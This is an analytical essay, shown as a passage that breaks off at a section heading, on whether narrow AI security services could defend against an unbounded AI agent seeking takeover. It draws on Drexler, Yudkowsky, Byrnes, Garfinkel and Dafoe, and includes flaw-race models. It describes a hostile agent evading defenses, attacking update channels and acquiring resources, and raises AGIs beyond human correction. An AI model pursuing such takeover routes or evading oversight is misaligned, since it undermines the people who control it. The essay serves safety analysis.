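# Can Bounded Defensive AI Services Hold Against an Unbounded Adversarial Agent?

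## The question and the terms it needs

Proposals for living with very capable AI often assign part of the defense to other AI systems. In one such proposal, developed mainly by the engineer Eric Drexler, many specialized systems share the work. Some search software for flaws, others watch networks or test new AI designs, and none pursues anything beyond its own job. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI-based security services could safely constrain later AI agents, even superintelligent ones. Critics reply that a hostile agent would look for whatever the specialists do not cover. Nobody has seen that contest at full scale, but limited defenders have faced attackers who choose their own methods in many smaller ones.

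A malware scanner on an office computer is about as limited as a defender can be. It compares files with attack signatures and blocks or removes those that match. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines attack signatures as characteristic patterns that help to identify an attack. The scanner's opponent might be an AI agent whose goal is to gain as much money and computing power as it can, with no end date. The agent may write malicious code that matches no known pattern, which is the kind of attack the scanner's makers planned for. It may also attack the scanner program, the channel that delivers its updates, or the staff who run it. Security engineers call the set of ways into a system its attack surface, and most of the attack surface here is outside the scanner's job.

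Attackers already use these side routes. In 2026 they exploited two flaws in Microsoft Defender, the scanner built into Windows, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (2026). One flaw could let an intruder who already had access to a machine gain the highest level of control over it, and the other could stop Defender from working.

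The update channel failed at eScan, an antivirus product of the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. On January 20, 2026, a compromised server sent out a malicious update for about two hours, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026). MicroWorld isolated the affected systems within an hour and took its global update service offline for more than eight hours. By then the update had altered the scanner's files and settings on customers' machines so that the scanner could no longer receive updates, and some customers had to get the repair from the company and install it by hand. Attackers usually target the staff with deceptive emails. NCSC (2016), a glossary from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the term "whaling" for such emails when they are aimed at senior executives.

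Help Net Security attributes neither attack to an AI agent. The routes are old, but a capable agent might be able to try all of them at once and for as long as it takes.

### Flaws, fixes and testers

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to do harm. The definition from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself, so a help desk that resets passwords for any caller who sounds confident has a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method, often a short program, for using a vulnerability to get something the attacker wants. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only machines where someone has installed it.

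A disgruntled researcher disclosed another Defender flaw on April 2, 2026, and released code that demonstrated the attack. Microsoft issued a patch on April 14. Attackers used the public code to exploit the flaw as a zero-day, according to SecurityWeek's *Recent Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Exploited as Zero-Day* (2026). Red Hat, a software company, calls the time between the publication of a flaw and the arrival of a fix the vulnerability window; here it lasted twelve days. In the NCSC glossary, a zero-day is a recently discovered flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. A wider sense, which fits the Defender case, covers any flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix.

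According to OODA Loop's *Recent Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Exploited as Zero-Day* (2026), the flaw was in the process that updates Defender's signatures. It was a timing error in which a program checks a file and uses it a moment later, so an attacker can swap the file in between. An attacker could use this to take over the computer.

Organizations stage attacks on themselves to find such weaknesses before an enemy does. A red team plays the attacker and a blue team defends, and either team can consist of people or AI systems. In the formal exercises that CISA describes, a neutral white team sets and monitors the rules. These rules limit what the red team can do, for example by putting staff email out of bounds. An adaptive attacker studies the defense and changes the attack until it works, without any agreed limits.

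### The offense-defense balance

Whether a defense holds depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The idea comes from military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with weak cybersecurity, credits Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) with an early formal version. They wrote about land war, where the balance is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. In general, if a defender spends D and the attacker must then spend A to get through, the balance is A/D, and a higher ratio is better for the defender.

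The ratio does not show which side has more money. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on its network and an intruder needs $500,000 to break in. The balance is 0.5, which favors offense, yet the firm is safe from an intruder who has only $300,000. If the ratio stayed at 0.5 whatever the two sides spent, a firm that outspent its attacker by more than two to one would always be secure. A defender can therefore be secure despite an unfavorable balance, provided it is rich enough and willing to pay.

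But the ratio changes with the amounts invested. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in simple models that as both sides invest more, the added investment favors offense at first and defense later, a pattern they named OD-scaling. A ratio measured between a small firm and a lone criminal may therefore be a poor guide to a contest between a state and a well-resourced AI agent.

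It also differs by domain, because the things that cost money differ. A software maker can copy a finished patch to a million machines for almost nothing, while an army has to build each interceptor missile. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is thin support for a claim about a whole field, but it is enough reason not to assume that a result about software also holds for pathogens. Even within software, AI's effect is mixed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports Andrew Lohn's (2025) view that AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, and may speed up the discovery of flaws, while also helping defenders design systems with fewer flaws.

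### What "bounded" can mean

A bounded service is an AI system that does one kind of task within set limits of time, resources and authority, and has no goals beyond the task. Drexler's talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) describes the core idea as work done "in bounded time with bounded resources". His standard example is machine translation, where the system translates a sentence and has no goals for what happens afterward. An unbounded agent pursues an open-ended goal and may use any means, in any domain, that serves it.

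Neither intelligence nor the word "agent" distinguishes a bounded service from an unbounded agent. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives and still only translate. A self-driving car plans and acts in the world, but Drexler counts it as a service because each trip is a task with an end.

A narrow subject does not make a goal bounded either. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking to him around 1990 that a system told to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The phrase "best possible" sets no limit on effort. Extra machinery would not help a system told to choose a good move within ten seconds on one computer. Drexler means limits of this sort when he calls practical tasks bounded in scope and duration. The limits have to cover the means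 and the stopping point as well as the topic.

"Bounded" can still refer to three different properties, and arguments about defense go wrong when they confuse them. A system may have a narrow task. It may have limited authority, meaning that it can read, change or command only a few things. Or it may be fixed, meaning that it stays the same while it is under attack. None of these implies the others. Defender has a narrow task but wide authority, since a scanner must be able to inspect and remove files almost anywhere on the machine. This authority makes a flaw in Defender so useful to an intruder. Defender is also not fixed, because its engine and malware definitions update automatically by default. Microsoft Security Essentials, an older scanner, uses the same engine and does the same narrow job. According to Help Net Security, it may still run on some old versions of Windows, but Microsoft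 no longer updates it. Such a copy is a fixed defense, so an attacker who finds a way past it can use the same method next year.

A scanner built on machine learning illustrates the difference between narrow and fixed. Suppose its maker retrains it every night. On Tuesday, a million copies scan files with the same model and send suspicious ones back to the maker, but none of the copies learns anything. Overnight, a separate development process adds those files to the training data, then trains, tests and ships a new model. On Wednesday, the copies recognize an attack that got past them the day before. Each copy is narrow and stays the same during its day of service, while the adaptation takes place in the development process. Drexler relies throughout on this separation between providing a service and developing or upgrading the system that provides it. He expects central development to learn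 faster than any single copy could, because it pools the experience of all of them.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. An attacker with a new method can use it until the next update, so the length of the update cycle matters as much as the quality of the model. Attackers can also target the update channel itself. The eScan attackers got a malicious program past the scanner and also blocked further updates, so the defense could no longer adapt.

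Retraining is also limited because it only makes the scanner better at scanning. If the next attack is a phone call to the help desk, adding malicious files to the training data won't help, because phone calls are not in the scanner's specification. A specification is the written or trained-in account of what a defense must detect or prevent, along with the assumptions it rests on. A person or another service has to notice that phone calls are missing and commission a new defense. Such omissions tend to collect at a seam, a boundary between two defended systems that neither fully guards, such as the link between a scanner and the server that feeds it.

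### The two rival claims

The argument for the attacker is that one gap is enough, while the defender must find and close them all. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of AI agents in hacking contests, collects further arguments from earlier papers: repairs are expensive and slow to reach the machines that need them, as in hospitals, and attackers can tolerate frequent failure and rerun an AI-generated attack, whereas a defense has to be reliable and must not shut down the system it protects. An unbounded agent also doesn't have to stay in the domain where the defenders are strong.

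The case for the defender starts with resources. Governments and large firms together have far more money and computing power than a newly hostile agent is likely to have at first. They can also read their own source code, place sensors where they like and rearrange a network overnight. They can verify a design before they rely on it, and they can duplicate whatever must not fail. Finding a single gap is also seldom enough for the attacker. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that an attack usually takes several actions. Each action gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

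Some invented numbers show how both sides can reason correctly and still disagree. The attacker's argument starts with 100 defensive services, each with a 1 percent chance of containing a gap that the attacker can find. If the chances are independent, the probability that no service has a gap is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The defender's argument starts with an attack that takes five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of going unnoticed. The probability that all five go unnoticed is 0.7 to the power of 5, or about 17 percent. But if the attacker gets twenty independent tries without penalty, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 percent.

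The 97 percent therefore depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If every detected attempt leads to a patch or exposes the attacker, failures set the attacker back, the attempts are not independent, and the figure falls. The layers may not be independent either. Five checks that all run on the same flawed software can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A defender can learn from a loss only if the attack is recoverable, meaning that the damage can be undone and the defender gets another chance.

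The attacker's claim would be supported by cases in which well-funded defenders who updated regularly still lost to cheap attacks, especially through routes that no specification covered. The defender's claim would be supported by cases in which each further success cost the attacker more than it cost the defender to prevent, or in which defenders caught capable attackers partway even though the attackers were free to choose their methods. A fixed defense that loses to an adaptive attacker doesn't support either claim very well, because it may have lost for lack of updates rather than because its task was narrow. A system's survival is also weak evidence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* observes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so some systems survive only because nobody has attacked them yet, and AI could supply the missing capacity.

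*Cybersecurity AI* is a direct but limited test of this question. Its AI agents played attack/defense contests, in which each side tries to break into the other's systems while protecting its own and keeping them running. When a defense counted only if the service stayed available, the difference between the agents' success at defending and at gaining initial access was not statistically significant. The paper interprets this as near-parity and as a sign that an advantage for offense is not inevitable, though a difference may exist without reaching statistical significance. The contest also held both sides to shared constraints, so it did not test an unbounded attacker.

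## Drexler's proposal for a defended world, and the objections

Drexler's proposed defense depends on a far less equal match than those hacking contests. In two short sections of his 2019 report, he argues that people could use highly capable AI services to prepare defenses before any hostile agent exists, and that a superintelligent agent arriving in such a world might still be unable to take it over. He does not assume that anyone has learned to build an agent with human values. He also accepts that, without restraints, the same services could build dangerous agents for anyone who asked.

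### Enormous capabilities and exclusive ones

The argument starts from a definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom listed six tasks at which an AI system might have "superpowers": amplifying intelligence, economic production, developing technology, planning strategy, hacking software and manipulating people. An agent has one of these superpowers only if its ability at the task substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses the word "supercapability" for an ability that is merely enormous by present standards.

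Suppose an AI system can find in one night every software flaw that a thousand experts would find in a year. That is a supercapability, and if only one agent has it, it may also be a superpower. But if the large software makers have run similar systems for two years and patched what they found, the agent still has the supercapability but few flaws left to exploit.

In the classic account of AI takeover, one agent improves itself to superintelligence while the people it confronts have only weak AI. Drexler doubts this order of events because AI research is becoming automated through many separate tools, and he expects the abilities such an agent would need to be available first as services. He still says that AI applied to AI research could open a large gap between the leading developer and the next, and that the leader's advantage could then be decisive. That gap depends on who has what and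 when, which people can influence, and not on intelligence alone.

### Preparing before there is an enemy

Societies already rely on defensive services such as policing, military intelligence and arms control. But many so-called defenses can also be used to attack. A state that builds missiles to deter its neighbor alarms the neighbor, which then builds its own. Drexler imagines using superintelligent services to design impartial, purely defensive protection during a period when nobody opposes the work. He expects a civilization could put vast resources into this, because almost all its goals depend on its security. His plan has four steps.

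The work begins with AI red and blue teams competing to design attacks and defenses, with simulations used to determine which side would win. The aim is to find conditions under which the defenses stop the attacks by a wide margin. Drexler suggests that the simulations should favor the attackers in quality and the defenders in quantity. If the red team proposes a swarm of attack drones, for example, the simulated drones might fly ten times as fast as any that engineers can build, while the blue team gets a thousand interceptors for each drone.

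Drexler does not spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. Nobody can know beforehand how good a superintelligent attacker's technology will be, so the simulation should assume better technology than expected. The defender chooses the number of interceptors, and a civilization with years to prepare can build far more than a new agent could. A defense that wins on these terms can tolerate up to a tenfold error in the estimate of drone speed. However, the margin covers only errors in the factors that the designers thought to vary. It would not prevent a common-cause failure, such as an attack on a flawed control program that all thousand interceptors share.

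Drexler says that a thorough competition would also need a good approximation to what Bostrom calls technological completion, a state in which people have worked out essentially all possible technologies. They would need only the designs and would not have to build everything, but that is still a lot to require of a first step.

The second step is to deploy the winning security services before anyone needs them, with more equipment and computing power than the exercises required. The third is surveillance of physical capabilities, to gather enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the physical threat that any untrusted actor could pose. The fourth is to apply physical security measures that prevent those threats. Crude measures might require tight limits on the physical resources that people may control, while well-designed ones could be milder. Drexler repeatedly says that the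 limits should not be excessively conservative. Few people would accept a service that counted every chemical plant as a weapons factory, even if it would be safe in a sense.

A cap on how much weapons-grade uranium a group can obtain works whatever the group plans to do with it, whereas a malware scanner has to recognize an attack. But some attacks need very little equipment. Persuading an official or copying a program to another server leaves few physical traces. Drexler's defense against hacking relies on software with mathematically proved security properties, and he cites the operating system seL4.

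Drexler calls all this "only an abstract sketch" and doesn't explain how to get there, what laws would govern the services, or how rival powers would come to accept them. He considers it better than a familiar alternative, in which one extremely powerful agent with the right values takes control of the world. He argues that people could not agree on the values or trust the agent, and that powerful states would probably act against it before it succeeded. This comparison gives a reason to work on the defended world, but it doesn't show that anyone could build it in time.

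### The password file

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. The dialogue is about secure software and the design of AI systems, but its argument is directly relevant to the design competition.

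Coral first explains why an intelligent attacker is worse than bad luck. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2 to the power of 8,000 possible inputs, or about 10 to the power of 2,400. If 10 to the power of 100 of them make the program misbehave, that is only one input in 10 to the power of 2,300. A computer trying a billion random inputs per second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one. A defense can therefore pass any realistic amount of random testing and still fail against a deliberate search.

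Her main example is the file in which a computer keeps its users' passwords. A cautious programmer, worried that an attacker might read the file, hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it. But a computer that can decrypt the file must keep the key somewhere, and the attacker may steal the key too. Amber replies that the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places. But an attacker who has the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can collect the other keys the same way. Each hiding place also needs more code, which may contain the flaw that lets the attacker in.

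Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the two values. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, which the system doesn't accept as passwords, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file. A user may still pick an obvious password, or an attacker may read it from memory just after the user types it. Coral would also keep protecting the file, as a second line of defense.

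Yudkowsky uses the term "ordinary paranoia" for Amber's method of imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper part of what security professionals call a security mindset is finding the assumptions that safety depends on and removing as many as possible. On this view, adding layers is useful mainly as a backup. Coral describes an amateur who applies twenty home-made ciphers in sequence, confident that nobody could break all twenty. Coral predicts that an intern at the US National Security Agency would break them in an afternoon. In the earlier calculation, a five-step attack had about a 17 percent chance of going unnoticed, but only if the five checks failed independently. Coral argues that a skilled attacker looks for the one route that defeats them all.

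A defensive service designed against a list of threats is in Amber's position. Its makers can lengthen the list, but the attacker can look for something that isn't on it. Drexler's red team partly addresses this, because it deliberately searches for unlisted attacks and might be far more inventive than any human team. But it searches within a simulation that somebody wrote. If the simulation includes a data center's computers but not its cooling plant, the red team can't discover an attack through the cooling plant, however many rounds it runs.

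Omissions of this kind can look harmless to everyone involved. The MIRI dialogue quotes a story about companies that sent automated emails from a made-up "do not reply" address at a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. Every mail server had worked correctly. The failure occurred at the boundary between each company's system and the outside world, where the company had assumed that nobody would receive the replies.

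Part of Yudkowsky's argument favors the defender. Coral says that if a system has no way to misbehave, it doesn't matter whether the attacker is cleverer than the designer. A bounded service might come closer to that than a general one. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral compares two operating systems. OpenBSD, which was designed for security, can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because OpenBSD's developers couldn't review that much code with the same care. A small task leaves fewer assumptions to check. But Coral counts everything exposed to an attacker, and everything those parts interact with, as a liability, so a hundred small services that constantly exchange data may lose much of the benefit.

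Coral is also pessimistic about anything new. Builders of a simple website can copy practices that experts have already tested, while builders of an unfamiliar system have to invent their own. A worldwide network of AI security services would be very unfamiliar. One reader of the sequel objected that companies sensibly accept imperfect security, since a bank can absorb a modest amount of fraud each year. Coral says much the same about products that can't do serious damage. The reader's point holds for recoverable attacks, but it is little reassurance where a single successful attack would do irreversible harm.

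### Destruction, reluctance and distrust

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, asks whether good AGIs could protect people from bad ones, where an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual work. He expects the defenders to fail in many scenarios, even with powerful AI of their own. The problems he lists include an imbalance between offense and defense, a shortage of resources and people's lack of trust in the good AGIs. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

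The imbalance matters most where an attacker is willing to destroy things. Seth Herd, in an online comment recommending Byrnes's essay, names existing nuclear weapons as the biggest risk. Defenders can't counter such a threat with a similar one. Retaliation may deter a government with cities to lose, but it is unclear what would deter a program with copies on thousands of servers. Drexler's best reply is that defenders don't need to match an attacker's destructive power if they keep the weapons out of its reach, which is the purpose of physical surveillance and security measures. This is more plausible for weapons that nobody has built yet. Existing nuclear arsenals belong to governments that do not trust one another, and a service guarding all of them would need access that no government now gives.

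Byrnes concludes that only extreme measures might work: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, letting friendly AGIs do the defending without keeping the power to correct them or switch them off, or building a massive defense system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He considers all three unlikely, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use AGI aggressively and partly because an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous. The third resembles Drexler's plan, except that the defenses come after the catastrophe, and Drexler would reply that people should start earlier. Measures prepared over years can be milder than those improvised in an emergency. Without that preparation, though, the defenders are left with roughly the choices Byrnes describes.

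The services model has a better answer to the problem of distrust. In Drexler's proposal, some services would propose plans, others would look for flaws in them, and people would choose among the options. He argues that developers can prevent these systems from colluding. If so, people could rely on these checks instead of the loyalty of a single AI system. The checks are weaker if the proposers and critics are trained on the same data and so have the same blind spots, because they can then miss the same attack without colluding.

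### Defenders who have to obey the law

An unbounded agent can steal money and break into servers to run more copies of itself, which its opponents mostly can't do. Barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that if a defensive AI system does what its owners want, a court can hold those owners liable. They think this restriction would be hard to escape because the public would react more strongly to lawbreaking by more powerful AI systems.

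How much the law restricts a defender depends on who operates it. Barten and Martin describe five possibilities. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but do little on anyone else's. A police force has wider powers, but only on its own territory and only after someone breaks the law, so it could not stop an agent that gained control by lawful persuasion. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war. A secret service can also act abroad, as long as it is not discovered. The last possibility is an AI system that takes over the functions of the state and may do whatever the constitution allows. It would have the most freedom to act and would be the most dangerous if its makers got its goals wrong.

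Barten and Martin acknowledge that lawful defenders have advantages too. They can use money and staff openly, people are more likely to believe them, and the authorities will cooperate with them. A fugitive agent has to hide much of what it does, which puts it at a disadvantage. Legislatures could also give defenders wider powers, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules might themselves threaten citizens and would be hard to pass while few people understand the danger. Drexler's unopposed period would help, because a legislature could debate a security service's powers at length before the service had to use them.

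### Decisions among many services

Readers of Drexler's work have objected that a collection of services could be slower than a single agent. The agent can keep the whole situation in view and decide and act immediately, while the services have to pass information to one another, reconcile their advice and perhaps wait for a human decision. In a fast conflict, the agent could be several moves ahead. Some of these readers conclude that the defending side will need unified "guardian" agents. Others expect armed forces to remove people from their decisions one step at a time, each fearing that a rival has automated slightly more.

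Drexler answers by separating tactics from strategy. Services can respond to an attack at machine speed, within policies people have already approved, while people deliberate about the larger choices at their own pace and with excellent advice. Many defenses already work this way, such as firewalls that block connections without waiting for a person's approval. The difficult cases are actions that are both urgent and drastic, such as cutting a country's hospitals off from the internet to stop malicious code from spreading. Someone would have to decide beforehand when a service may do that.

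The MIRI dialogue contains a partial remedy, although Yudkowsky proposes it for the AI system that people want to control. He would have the system stop and wait when it discovers a new capability, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator noticing trouble in time. Security services could apply the same rule to their own networks by blocking any unfamiliar operation until someone approves it. A slow decision would then inconvenience the defenders rather than make them less secure. The defenders couldn't enforce the rule on machines they don't control, and an attacker could exploit it by provoking stoppages.

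### Can services handle what nobody has seen before?

Scott Alexander reviewed the report sympathetically in *Book Review*, a 2019 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He pictures superintelligent services that notice rogue agents, plan campaigns against them and design weapons to fight them. But he wonders whether a system can learn such work without general intelligence. Developers can train a translation system on millions of examples, but there are almost no examples of defending a country against nuclear attack, and people who plan for it draw on a general sense of how the world works.

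According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler answers that a system with broad knowledge can still provide a service. It might need a detailed model of the world and the ability to learn as it goes, but not open-ended goals. This fits the definition of a bounded service, but it makes the defenders look less like a collection of simple tools. At least some of them would have to reason about nearly everything an attacker might do, so the plan's safety would depend entirely on the limits on their purpose and authority.

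Alexander also questions which kind of system will come first. If developers train AI systems in simulated worlds, as evolution in a sense trained humans, the systems that do best may have drives of their own. Systems that choose what to examine next may also learn better than those that don't. He expects pressure to build agents in any case, because they would be more effective, and says he does not understand why Drexler disagrees. He ends the review without taking a side.

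### Three premises

The proposal works only if the defenders have a head start. Drexler expects any one AI system to face a world with more total AI capability than its own, but he also says that rapid progress with private tools could leave one developer far ahead of the rest. In 2023, after the arrival of large language models, he wrote that general agents might be more directly accessible than people had thought. Careful work also takes longer. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral's optimistic minimum for making a new kind of system secure is two extra years or 50 percent more development time, whichever is less. If a careless team needs two years, an equally able careful team needs at least three. Better tools would not close the gap, because a careless team with the same tools would also work faster.

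A long head start is of little use if the defenders prepare for the wrong threats, so whether they can cover all the attacks that could succeed is a separate question. Barten and Martin state that the whole defense fails if offense wins in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover, which they call the single domain theorem. This is true almost by definition, but it is still unclear which domains are sufficient, and they admit that they don't know how strong an attacker would have to be in any of them. Herd, commenting on their essay, thinks that defenses of this kind could hold against AGI for months or years, but not against a system that invents and plans at a truly superhuman level. Barten replied that people disagree partly because they imagine attackers of very different strength, and that they might agree about the balance between offense and defense if they all considered the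 same scenario.

The defenders also need permission to act. Barten and Martin consider a company that owns a dangerous AI system and either doesn't believe it is dangerous or wants it to take over. Without the owner's consent, perhaps only the police could intervene, and only if the system had broken a law. Drexler hopes powerful, risk-averse actors will find enough common interest to agree on shared security services, but he acknowledges that his sketch leaves open how they might do so.

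## A model of the race to find software flaws

Drexler wants defenders to use a head start to do an enormous amount of work. Whether that work would make them safe depends on how the advantage shifts as both sides increase their effort. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe studied an army holding a border and programmers hunting for flaws in software. Their results favor a well-prepared defender, but only under assumptions that an open-ended attacker would try to break.

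### From a ratio to a function

Both cases use a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study conflict. The function takes what the attacker invests, A, and what the defender invests, D, and gives the success that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

S is a measure of success, such as the area of captured territory, and E[S] is its average over many repetitions of the contest. Investment can mean money, military capability or the welfare a country gives up to pay for its forces.

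Unlike a fixed ratio, the function allows the balance to change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from it. The first, the ratio for success, starts from a level of success S* that the attacker wants:

R(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

This measure divides D by A, so it rises when attacking gets easier, while A/D falls. The second measure, success from a ratio, gives the attacker's expected success, F(D/R*, D), when the defender always spends R* times as much as the attacker. The contest has offensive scaling if the attacker's expected success rises as both budgets grow, and defensive scaling if it falls. OD-scaling is offensive scaling at low budgets followed by defensive scaling at high ones.

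### Holding a border

A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as valuable as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the shorter wall. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of their cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

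Their model has N points where an attacker might strike. At most M units of force can usefully fit at one point, since a denser crowd gets in its own way and makes an easy target for artillery. The attacker needs more than B times the defender's force at a point to break through there. A traditional rule of thumb sets B at three. S is the size of the force that gets through:

E[S] = the sum over points i = 1 to N of max{0, aᵢ − B·d}

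where aᵢ = max{0, min{M, A − M(i − 1)}} is the attacking force at point i, and d = min{M, D/N} is the defending force at every point.

Under the formula for aᵢ, the attacker fills one point to its limit before sending force to the next. The defender is assumed to be unable to anticipate where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. Neither side could do better by changing its plan alone, so this pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the defender keeps most of its force near the border, that all points are alike and that no reinforcements arrive during a battle. To break through, the attacker must destroy the whole defending force at a point, and each side's losses are proportional to the other's initial force.

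The charts in the paper use ten points, a B of two and an M of one unit. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker puts everything at one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units each, the formula gives a breakthrough of 1.2 units. With four, the breakthrough falls to 0.8. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there.

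This pattern remained when Garfinkel and Dafoe added reinforcements or used a more realistic rule for losses. An older and far more detailed model by Biddle and colleagues (1991), with several dozen parameters, also produced it.

### Finding flaws

In the software model, the attacker is anyone trying to acquire zero-days for a system, and the defender is everyone with an interest in patching it. N is now the number of flaws in the system, and a unit of effort is the amount that finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days is:

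E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction the defender misses. With ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side spends one unit of effort. This rises to 2.5 when each spends five units, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. The ratio for success rises and falls in the same way. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs only two units against a defender who spends five, but ten units against a defender who spends nine.

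Garfinkel and Dafoe state three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find. The formula also treats a flaw as useless to the attacker once the defender has found it, as if every patch reached every machine at once.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders rarely find the same flaws as attackers, so hunting for flaws does little to disarm attackers. His argument fits the model when both sides have found only a small fraction of the flaws. It no longer applies once the defender has found nearly all of them.

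The border and the software have four things in common, which together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- A defender who fully covers a point defeats the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker probably has much better coverage than the defender at one or more points.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at any point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

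Not every contest meets these conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt, for instance, that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to cover every path a missile might take. They also treat each conflict as a single round. They expect the pattern would usually hold over further rounds but have not studied this in depth.

### A hundred flaws, and one more

An invented example, which is not from their paper, shows how much depends on the second condition. A system has 100 flaws. Each side finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort it spends per flaw. At x = 0.7 a searcher finds about half the flaws, and each further 0.7 finds about half of what remains, so the last few are expensive. The attacker wins by holding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If both sides spend the same, the attacker's chance of winning is:

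1 − [1 − (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x)]^100

| Effort per flaw (x) | Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker holds | Attacker's chance of winning | Chance with one extra flaw outside the defender's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 25 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 49% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.03 | 3% | 99.97% |

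The fourth column shows OD-scaling. In the middle of the range, the defender has found half of the flaws and is still almost certain to lose. A richer defender gains little at the low end. If the attacker spends 0.01 per flaw and the defender doubles its spending from 0.01 to 0.02, the attacker's chance falls by less than half a percentage point. If the attacker spends 5 and the defender goes from 5 to 10, the chance falls from 49 percent to about 0.5 percent. Greater resources, the main advantage Drexler gives the defenders, help most when the search is already close to complete.

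The last column adds one flaw of a kind that the defender's service doesn't look for. For example, the service might check the code for memory errors, while the extra flaw is a password-reset procedure that doesn't verify the caller's identity. At x = 8 the attacker now wins almost surely. An attacker who spends only 0.7 per flaw, less than a tenth of the defender's 8, still wins about half the time. More spending on the same service can't help, because the service has no chance of finding this flaw at any budget.

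Scale therefore favors the defender only where its search covers everything the attacker might search. A bounded service can find all the flaws its specification covers, but N in the formula counts only those. The defender doesn't know N in advance, so a service that has stopped finding new flaws may have found them all or may be unable to recognize the rest.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, limit their forecasts with a distinction borrowed from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Quantitative change is more of an existing kind of force, and qualitative change is a new kind, such as the tank or the phishing email. They consider quantitative change easier to forecast, because people work out the tactics for a new kind of force partly by trial and error. The extra flaw in this example is a qualitative change for a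 service that was never built to look for it.

For flaws of a known kind, they cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who suggests that tools will eventually be able to find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software. Defenders who search their own code with powerful AI models, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, are trying to get past the dangerous middle of the table before attackers have similar tools.

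### The order of the search

Assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated does not particularly favor either side. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws. The attacker finds about 25 flaws that the defender missed if both search in random order, none if they search in the same order, and 50 if they start from opposite ends of the list.

Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise find that more overlap between the flaws each side finds favors the defender. They suggest that highly optimized tools might overlap more than human searchers do, which could offset some of the early advantage that automation gives attackers. That is plausible if both sides run similar tools and neither tries to avoid the flaws the other will find. But an adaptive attacker who can get a copy of the defender's tool could run it first, then look for flaws it misses. A defender could respond by using several tools with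 different methods and keeping some of them private.

### New code and late patches

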